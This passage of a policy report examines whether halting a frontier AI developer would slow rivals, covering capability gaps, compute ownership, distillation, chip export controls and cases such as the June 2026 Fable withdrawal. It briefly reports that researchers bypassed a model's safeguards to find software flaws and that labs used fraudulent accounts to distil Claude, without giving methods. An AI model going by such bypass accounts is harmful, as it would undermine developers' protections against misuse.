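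The size of the gap also depends on the task. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at designing web pages in July 2026, which Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated as the end of the American lead. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported tests of the same model on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

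| Models compared | Tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | Combined index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Chinese and American, since 2023 (Epoch AI) | Combined index | 7 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American, April 2026 (CAISI) | Five subjects, including unpublished tests | 8 months |
| The same model | Tests that DeepSeek chose | 2 months |
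| Open-weight and closed, mid-2026 (AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute) | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight and closed, October 2026 (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*) | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Some reports give the gap as a percentage instead. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, puts it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. A percentage is hard to convert into time, because scores bunch together when every good model gets nearly all the questions right.

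All these measurements compare released models, but Epoch AI points out that leading companies sometimes withhold their best ones. When they do, the true gap is longer than the measured one. The hacking results probably matter most for safety, and open-weight models have been catching up there. AISI had measured a gap of six to 10 months in earlier models.

### How much compute explains

A rival with enough chips could replace a halted leader quickly if capability comes mainly from compute, but less easily if it comes mainly from the leader's private techniques. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimated how much of the variation in test scores among 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 came from training compute, progress shared by the whole field, the particular developer, and the particular model.

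Using ten times the compute multiplied a model's odds of answering correctly by about 2.2, which would raise its accuracy from 50 percent to 69 percent. Methods that the whole field adopted between early 2023 and late 2024 improved performance by as much as 7.5 times the compute would. Across all the models, compute explained 32 percent of the variation in performance, and the developer's identity explained 14 percent.

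At the frontier, compute mattered far more. The best model in the first part of the period, Meta's Llama 2, scored 30 percent, and the best in the last part, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85 percent. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much training compute. The researchers estimate that this increase alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose. The actual gain was smaller because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards. They conclude that compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance, and that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without more compute.

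The study is weaker evidence about the leaders' private techniques than its title suggests. It includes few models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the uncertainty in its estimate of each company's advantage is nearly as large as the estimate. It relies on outsiders' guesses about how much compute the largest closed models used, although compute still mattered most when the researchers removed those models. It also excludes reasoning models, which depend more on new techniques. Some of what it counts as a developer's own skill may come from other developers' models. For example, Microsoft appears to use compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, but it trained its small Phi models partly on text generated by OpenAI's models.

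Better methods also let followers reach earlier levels of capability with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level had halved about every eight months since 2012. Researchers disagree about whether large developers benefit more than small ones. The 2024 paper found little sign that the gains depended on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that they depend heavily on it, and that the largest developers have gained efficiency by a factor of tens of thousands while small ones have gained far less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the evidence for this dependence as conclusive. In the extreme case it models, a better algorithm adds nothing until the developer has enough compute to use it.

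If gains do depend on scale, knowing the method helps a developer without chips much less, and limits on compute would slow both the discovery and the use of new methods. However, Mertens and colleagues found the largest savings in compute among small models. The compute needed to reach one modest score fell 50-fold among major developers in about two years. The two findings are compatible if small models improved mainly through better data and copying from larger models, while new designs mostly helped the largest runs.

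### Distillation

Followers have less compute than the leaders but stay fairly close in capability. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together, according to Epoch AI. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, both triple their compute every year, and better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of capability every eight months, the follower's effective compute grows about 8.5-fold a year (3 from added compute × 2.8 from better methods). At that rate, it needs about 13 months to match what the leader can do today. Most measured gaps between followers and leaders are much shorter.

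Methods may have improved faster since 2023 than this assumes. Another likely explanation is distillation, which Epoch AI cautiously estimates lets a developer match a range of abilities with several times less compute. If the saving is fivefold, our follower has only a twofold gap left to close, which would take about four months.

Distillation does not require much text. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But the copy gets worse as the student model gets smaller. R1 scored 80 percent on a difficult mathematics competition, while a student model with 32 billion parameters scored 73 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 29 percent. Distilled models may also do well on the tests their makers had in mind but worse elsewhere. A follower that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task probably still has to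 do its own reinforcement learning.

The American government regards distillation as the basis of China's progress. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models. The agencies said these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy", according to CyberScoop. Their advisory lists the models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Anthropic had already alleged that three of the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, as Fox News reported in *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*.

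Reuters then reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents, and AsiaOne published the findings in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one of the papers, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. Chinese companies have since written software to automate such work and hired specialists to prepare the material. In official documents, the government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but does not tell companies to distil American models.

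Chinese officials do not deny that their companies distil. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, they defended it to American officials as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. The Chinese embassy in Washington had called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claims that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. Distillation is legal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers, in turn, now build products on Chinese open-weight models.

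Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both governments have an interest in their version. The counts of accounts and exchanges prove large-scale copying, but not how far behind the companies would be without it. Kimi K3's results may be better evidence. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* presents the model's weakness at hacking as support for the allegations. American companies block many dangerous hacking requests, so there is less for others to copy. But Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking.

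If the leaders stopped producing better models to copy, the follower in the example would reach each new level 13 months, rather than four, after the leader would have. The Shanghai researchers similarly warned their own side that relying on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

This would hardly matter if only one company halted. OpenAI and Google rely on their own research as much as Anthropic does, and have little need of Anthropic's outputs. Chinese developers could go on distilling whichever American models were still improving. A halt by all the American frontier developers would be different, because there would be no improving American models left to copy. Amodei's prediction that authoritarian countries "would simply keep going" is therefore weakest for a halt of this kind, which is the case he applied it to. They would probably keep going,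 but more slowly than the present gap suggests, at least once they had caught up with the last American models.

A leader can get part of this effect without halting, by releasing its best models late or only to customers it trusts. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that distilled abilities may not last as companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But Chinese developers are also becoming less dependent on the leader's models, because they now have strong models of their own to learn from and their researchers have made notable advances in efficiency. Their main shortage is compute, and Epoch AI doubts that any combination of copying and ingenuity can fully overcome a tenfold shortage.

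## How concentrated computing power is, and what that makes controllable

A company that knows how to train a frontier model still needs tens of thousands of advanced chips, and few companies can make them or afford so many. A government can therefore restrict compute much more easily than knowledge. But developers need less compute every year to reach a given capability, so a restriction that works now gradually stops working.

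### Who makes the chips

Manufacturers use lithography machines to print a chip's circuits onto silicon with light. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes machines that use it. Nvidia and most other AI chip designers own no factories and send their designs to a foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC earned about 70 percent of the world's foundry revenue in 2025, according to the research firm TrendForce. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Nearly all of it comes from two South Korean companies and an American one.

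| Step | Leading companies | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced lithography machines | ASML | Probably none of its own until after 2030 |
| Fabrication | TSMC, followed by Samsung and Intel | SMIC fits half as many transistors into the same area |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT and XMC are only starting to increase production |
| AI chips | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | Huawei will make less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 |
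| Ownership of the chips | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle, with 71 percent | Just over 5 percent |

The assessments of Chinese manufacturing come from a study of Huawei by Epoch AI. The leading companies are all in the United States or in places that usually cooperate with it on technology policy. The US government also claims authority over foreign products that rely on American technology. A few governments could therefore decide who gets the newest chips.

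Kapoor and Narayanan's view that AI has no physical bottleneck seems too strong for the newest chips, since their supply chain depends on a single maker of lithography machines. But a developer can partly make up for worse chips by using more of them, while a bomb maker has no similar substitute for enriched uranium or plutonium.

### Who owns the compute and who uses it

Epoch AI counts compute in H100-equivalents, comparing each chip's peak speed with that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and perhaps 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI calculates that the five American companies in the table owned a smaller share of the total in early 2024, 63 percent, so ownership is becoming more concentrated.

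Google owned about a quarter of the total, or 5 million H100-equivalents. All Chinese companies together owned around a million, and their share has been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The million leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad.

The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that train frontier models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates of what the five largest developers were using in December 2025:

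| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

These add up to about 6.1 million, less than half of the compute operating at the time. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and many other workloads, so a developer that wanted to expand could still bid for it.

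OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies. A government could enforce a halt through those companies, but they could then rent the chips to someone else. Competitors already trade compute. In 2026 Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic.

Suppose Anthropic had halted at the end of 2025 and OpenAI had taken over all its chips. OpenAI's compute would have grown by 68 percent, which is about four and a half months of normal growth, since it had been quadrupling its compute every year. This is an extreme case, because several rivals would compete for the chips and would need many of them to serve Anthropic's former customers. But the American developers are so close in capability that even part of that gain could cancel much of the delay from a halt. A government that wanted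 the full delay would have to stop the company and keep its chips idle.

The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of its computing power was less than a year old at the end of that year. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Nvidia alone should ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than all chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. As long as growth continues near this rate, whoever controls new chips will soon control most of the compute, even without controlling the chips already installed.

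Governments can also see where most of the new chips go. As of November 2026, the largest AI data centre was the one Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana. It can supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which is more than the roughly 800 megawatts the city of San Diego uses on average. Colossus 2 in Tennessee has 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has 824. Microsoft is building a data centre in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

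Epoch AI finds such sites through satellite images, permits and company announcements. About 80 percent of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. It judged that one building at a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia was operating, partly because researchers could see fans turning on the cooling towers and cars out front (*Huawei Horinger*, 2026). Its database covers 86 sites with about 44 percent of the world's AI compute, according to *AI data centers*. A government with its own satellites and legal powers could presumably find more. But satellite images don't show what the chips are doing, so inspectors would need access to the buildings or to the cloud companies' records.

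### How many organisations could train a frontier model

The most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. In 2024 Epoch AI forecast that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. It attributed 47 to 67 percent of the cost of developing a model to hardware, 29 to 49 percent to research staff, and only 2 to 6 percent to energy.

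A company that wants to lead the field must spend far more than that, because it also has to find out what works. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, only about $500 million of it on the final training runs for models it released. Spending has risen steeply since. Between July and September 2026 alone, Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing and the infrastructure behind it, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

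Followers spend much less. Over roughly a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on compute for research and development, of which about $32 million (23 percent) went to final training runs. Z.ai spent $216 million, of which about $27 million (12 percent) went to final runs. Denain and Wu suggest that a follower can skip many experiments by learning from the leaders what works. MiniMax's larger share for final runs fits this explanation but Z.ai's share does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

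A single large training run also needs far fewer chips than the leaders have. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. At 30 percent of that speed, 100,000 of them would complete about 2.3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. That is more than 20 times 10^25, a level that GPT-4 was the first model to exceed. OpenAI had 17 times as many H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the Horinger data centre has 81,000. Even Reflection AI, a newer American company, rents about 0.1 gigawatts of capacity, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. That would power about 32,000 of Nvidia's recent GB300 chips, each more than twice as fast as an H100.

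By a reasonable count, then, five American developers have the compute to lead the field year after year. About six more in China train models that trail by some months. A few other companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon, own plenty of chips but have not shown that they can build a leading model. If one of the five halted, the other four would still have the means to continue, so halting a single company would not remove the technology. If all five halted, whether others could replace them would depend mainly on China's chips.

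### Cheaper for everyone

As costs fall, more organisations will be able to train a model of today's standard. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls this the access effect. Falling costs also give every developer a better model for the same money, which the paper calls the performance effect. Because this includes the developers that spend the most, they stay ahead even as capabilities spread.

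In their model, a developer invests *i* dollars in training. The price of hardware determines how many operations this buys, *f*ₕ(*i*), and the efficiency of the algorithms determines the performance *p* that those operations produce:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

The cost of reaching a given AI capability falls as chips and algorithms improve. AI chips have doubled the operations they provide per dollar about every two years. If better algorithms also halve the compute needed every eight months, the cost falls to a quarter of its previous level each year.

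Suppose a capability X would cost $1.6 billion to train today. A frontier developer can spend $400 million on a training run, a smaller company $25 million and a hobbyist $100,000, and these budgets stay the same.

| Years from now | Cost of training X | Who can afford X | What the frontier developer's best model would have cost today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.6 billion | Nobody | $400 million |
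| 1 | $400 million | The frontier developer | $1.6 billion |
| 3 | $25 million | The smaller company as well | $25.6 billion |
| 7 | About $100,000 | The hobbyist as well | $6.6 trillion |

The smaller company gets X two years after the frontier developer. By then, the frontier developer can train a model that would originally have cost 16 times as much as X. In general, if one developer spends *R* times as much as another and costs fall by a factor of *g* each year, the smaller one gets the same model log *R* / log *g* years later. If costs fell tenfold each year, as Ball expects, the wait in this example would be about 14 months.

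In reality, the largest investors keep raising their budgets. If the frontier developer tripled its spending every year, it would reach X after about seven months, 2.4 years before the smaller company. By the seventh year, the smaller company would be more than four years behind.

The leading developers' advantage also depends on whether extra performance is worth having. Pilz and colleagues use the example of reading handwritten digits, which computers have done with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s. Once the leaders get close to the maximum possible performance, others catch up. Harmful capabilities can have something like a ceiling too, because someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers only needs a model that is good enough to do it.

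Leaders might use their better models to find and repair the hospital's weaknesses first. Pilz and colleagues think this could work in computer security but are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. They think the time between a leader discovering a dangerous capability and malicious users getting it is crucial, because governments can use that time to prepare.

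The table shows a hobbyist waiting seven years, but hobbyists can get a capable model much sooner by downloading one that someone else trained. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real delay may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones to particular tests.

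The largest open-weight models are far too big for such a card. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Even compressed to four bits per parameter, it would take up 1,400 gigabytes, while the card in Epoch AI's estimate has 32 gigabytes of memory. Hobbyists have to use smaller models, some of them distilled from larger ones.

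Almost all of these models therefore depend on someone with a large cluster, who trained either the model itself or the larger one it copies. If nobody trained new frontier models, people could keep compressing and refining existing ones but would have nothing better to copy. A halt to frontier training could slow the spread of future capabilities to ordinary computers, but it could not take back what people had already downloaded.

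### Export controls as a test

The United States has tried to use the supply chain against China since October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia responded with slower versions that stayed within the limits, and a year later the government restricted those too. It extended the restrictions to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, but allowed them again a few months later. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200, and by April 2026 the company was preparing to export it.

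Controls on chips work only as long as governments are willing to give up the sales. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so such a shipment would have roughly quadrupled the compute Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

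Smuggling has weakened the controls but not defeated them. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024, and reports of tens of thousands more in 2025. That is a lot of chips for a single training run, but Chinese companies would need millions to come close to the American total.

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is the best test of whether a country can make its own substitutes for chips it cannot buy. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. These are equivalent to only 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, because Huawei's most powerful chip is about half as fast. About a third of the 1.5 million depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before export controls or smuggled in afterwards. The stockpile should run out this year. If Huawei then has only Chinese memory, its output could stay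 at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

More smuggling would not change this much. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get at home in 2028, its output would still be about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Its main weakness would then be the chips themselves, because SMIC cannot print circuits as fine as TSMC's. Huawei tries to compensate by connecting thousands of chips into one system, which is where Epoch AI considers it most competitive. But data moves more slowly between distant chips, and Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders need to judge how well the system works.

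Chinese developers have said they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that OpenAI could devote huge amounts of compute to research while his team needed most of its compute just to serve customers. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips.

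Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a more optimistic claim, made by a Huawei executive in 2025, that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions. Huawei has an interest in saying so because it sells chips, whereas developers have little to gain from telling customers that they lack compute. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses a stronger sign of progress, a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. If that is accurate, Chinese chips can already support large training runs, though at a higher cost.

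The export controls may also help Huawei in the long run. In the year to April 2026, it overtook Nvidia on paper as China's main source of AI compute. Developers who have to use its chips find software faults that Huawei can then fix. Epoch AI thinks this could make Huawei's chips improve faster than their specifications suggest, although the process is at an early stage.

The chip controls have kept China's share of the world's compute very small, but Chinese models still trail American ones by only months. This is partly because developers can distil the American models, which chip controls do not prevent. The controls support the view that governments can restrict the means of frontier training, but they also suggest that a large advantage in chips may delay rivals only modestly.

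### What governments can control, and for how long

A government that wants to stop new frontier training can act on chip sales, cloud contracts or data centres. These measures do little about models that people have already downloaded. The draft export controls that China's commerce ministry published in October 2026 have a similar limit. They cover 23 AI technologies but exempt technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, AsiaOne reported.

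Control over training is also temporary, because costs are falling. Suppose a government requires a licence for any training run above 10^26 operations. Under the same assumptions, about 43,000 H100s could complete such a run in 90 days, and renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $190 million. If the compute needed for the same capability halves every eight months, then in five years 240 H100s could train an equally capable model in the same time. If hardware also gets cheaper, that run would cost under $200,000.

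To keep the same capability under control, the government would have to keep lowering its licensing threshold until it covered clusters that many universities own. Treaties that limit compute face the same problem. Pilz and colleagues expect a coordinated pause to work only while few developers have access to the dangerous capability. A longer pause might require global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and they doubt that even this would give full control.

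The five-year figure assumes that algorithms keep improving at their past pace. A halt by one company would barely affect that pace. If all the large developers stopped, improvement would probably slow, because they run many of the experiments that produce it. The threshold would then stay useful for longer.

By 2030, chip controls might still keep Chinese developers well behind the frontier but no longer prevent them from training models much more capable than today's. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. But under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, about seven to ten times as much compute as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

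## Cases in which a model was withheld or a developer was stopped

Companies have held back finished models, and governments have blocked models or cut off the companies that make them. Nobody has halted a frontier developer to see what the others would do, but researchers can treat these interruptions as natural experiments and compare what happened before and after. Most of them briefly took away a product while the research continued, so they are better evidence of how fast customers find a substitute than of how fast rivals replace lost research.

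### Finished models that stayed private

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It published a paper on the design and released smaller versions in stages. In August, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size, which did about as well as OpenAI's on most of their tests. They had used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI's Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*.

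Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues pointed out in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being difficult to replicate. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, a programmer who made a separate attempt complains mostly about Google's software and its confusing documentation, which suggests that the design was not the main obstacle. OpenAI released the original in November, so Gokaslan and Cohen's replica shortened the public's wait from nine months to six. Such models later became much easier to train. By May 2024, the smallest GPT-2 could be trained from scratch in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024).

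The students had a published design to follow and smaller versions to compare with their own. OpenAI continued its research while it withheld GPT-2, and announced the much larger GPT-3 in May 2020. The case shows that withholding a well-described model delays others by a few months at most. It provides little evidence about what would have happened if OpenAI had stopped its research.

Anthropic quietly withheld the first version of Claude in 2022. It trained the model that spring but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up the AI race. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. OpenAI had built ChatGPT from a model it finished training in early 2022, so the two companies had independently reached a similar point at about the same time.

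By withholding Claude, Anthropic may have delayed by about half a year the rush of investment that followed ChatGPT, if a public Claude would have caused as much excitement. Nobody can check this, because Anthropic was much less well known than OpenAI. The decision evidently did not stop OpenAI from launching a similar product and gaining the users and the publicity.

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but considered the model so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The companies could use Mythos to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had anything as capable. The value of the restriction therefore depended on how long other developers took to catch up.

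In late June the Wall Street Journal reported a security firm's claim that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had equalled Mythos. Kahn (2026) thought the claim went too far in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*. GLM-5.2 could spot many of the same flaws as Mythos, but so could several other public models. Mythos was unusual because it could combine flaws into a working attack without human help, and Kahn saw no sign that GLM-5.2 could do that. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 in July support this distinction, since that model never took full control of its target.

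Other developers matched one part of Mythos's skill within three months, but the more dangerous part took Chinese developers longer. Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, said in June that his company could match Anthropic's Fable, a more heavily safeguarded version of a later Mythos model, before the first quarter of 2027, according to Reuters reporters Chen and Soni. That would be less than a year after the April announcement. American rivals were probably closer. By late June, the government was asking OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so officials may have considered it similarly dangerous, although the request doesn't establish how capable the model was.

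### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data at the end of March 2023. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, while it added privacy notices and age checks. Because the ban was sudden and applied to only one country, economists could compare Italians with people elsewhere.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They subtracted the change in the other countries' output after Italy banned ChatGPT from the change in Italy's, so that anything affecting all of Europe would cancel out. Italian output fell by about 50 percent in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered.

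The loss of a four-month-old chatbot does not easily explain a fall that large on its own. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought part of the disruption came from people looking for ways around the ban. They found a significant increase in the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and in searches for similar tools. Their later study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), however, found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. A separate study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimated that Italian programmers' productivity immediately fell by 8.7 percent.

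*Beyond Code* also found that during the ban, Italians searched much more for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country. Neither group of researchers could see who used one. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many employers forbid such tools on work computers, which would have limited their use. But any programmers who did get around the ban would have made its effect look smaller, so Kreitmeir and Raschky treat their estimates as a lower bound on the effect of losing ChatGPT.

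After the block, people often kept using ChatGPT itself through a VPN. A single country clearly has trouble keeping people away from a service that still runs abroad, even one that had existed for only four months. This is good evidence that use is hard to reverse, but it does not apply to training, because a developer needs tens of thousands of chips, which a VPN cannot supply.

### When staff or customers can go elsewhere

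The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023 is the best evidence that a company's staff might take its work to a rival. The board dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday, Microsoft had offered to hire him to lead a new AI laboratory, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to join him there unless the board resigned. Microsoft said it had jobs for all of them. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI agreed to reinstate Altman.

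Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers and had extensive rights to its technology. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they could probably have resumed most of their work within weeks or months. A board that tries to halt a company against its employees' wishes may therefore achieve little, and could strengthen a competitor.

However, the board had not ordered a halt. The employees were defending their chief executive, and many expected to sell valuable shares soon. Nobody knows how many would have left, because Altman returned before they had to decide. Staff who agreed that their work was too dangerous might behave differently, and reassigning them to safety and product work, as Geoffrey Irving proposes, would give them less reason to leave. Dan Shipper, who runs the technology newsletter Every, thought that even this short crisis disrupted OpenAI's momentum for months (Shipper, 2026, in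 *Fable, Disabled*).

Customers can also drop a developer quickly, at least formally. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank, Anthropic had refused to loosen contract terms that barred the government from using the models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given an American company, and Anthropic challenged it in court.

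OpenAI signed a contract to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems one day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Replacing Anthropic's models took longer. Parts of the National Security Agency had Mythos 5 until June, when they lost it because of the dispute, according to a Nextgov headline shown alongside Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that the Commerce Department kept its agreement to test Anthropic's models before release.

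A company that refuses a government contract on principle can evidently expect a rival to take it. But Anthropic lost only a customer and continued to train models and sell them to others, so the dispute provides no evidence of how rivals would respond to a halt in development.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

The American government came closer to stopping a frontier developer in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including those on its own staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models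 off for everyone but kept its older models running.

The export controls on Fable were the first the government had enforced against an AI model already in use, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein. Officials acted because Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. A senior official, quoted by the privacy association IAPP, called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, the abilities that worried the government remained available elsewhere throughout the ban.

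The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day, after about 18 days offline, with a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The episode helped create what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system.

Fable had been gaining users fast. The software company Vercel runs a service that passes companies' requests to many different models, and within four days Fable was receiving 22 requests on it for every 100 sent to Anthropic's Opus 4.8. But customers who lost Fable could go back to Opus, and most of the data suggest that many did. Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's service fell from 65 percent in May to 61 percent in June, but it had been about 61 percent in April too. OpenAI's share rose from 13.3 to 16.1 percent (Vercel's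 *AI Gateway Production Index*, 2026).

Anthropic's traffic on OpenRouter, a similar service, was more than a fifth higher during the ban than before Fable's release, though it had grown more slowly than the market. In the week before the release, Anthropic had 19.1 percent of about 24 trillion tokens, or 4.6 trillion. In the last full week of June, during the ban, it had 17.6 percent of about 32 trillion, or 5.6 trillion. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post about OpenRouter, argues that the ban did real damage. Anthropic's share did fall from 20.7 percent in the week of Fable's release, but the launch had just raised it from 19.1 percent.

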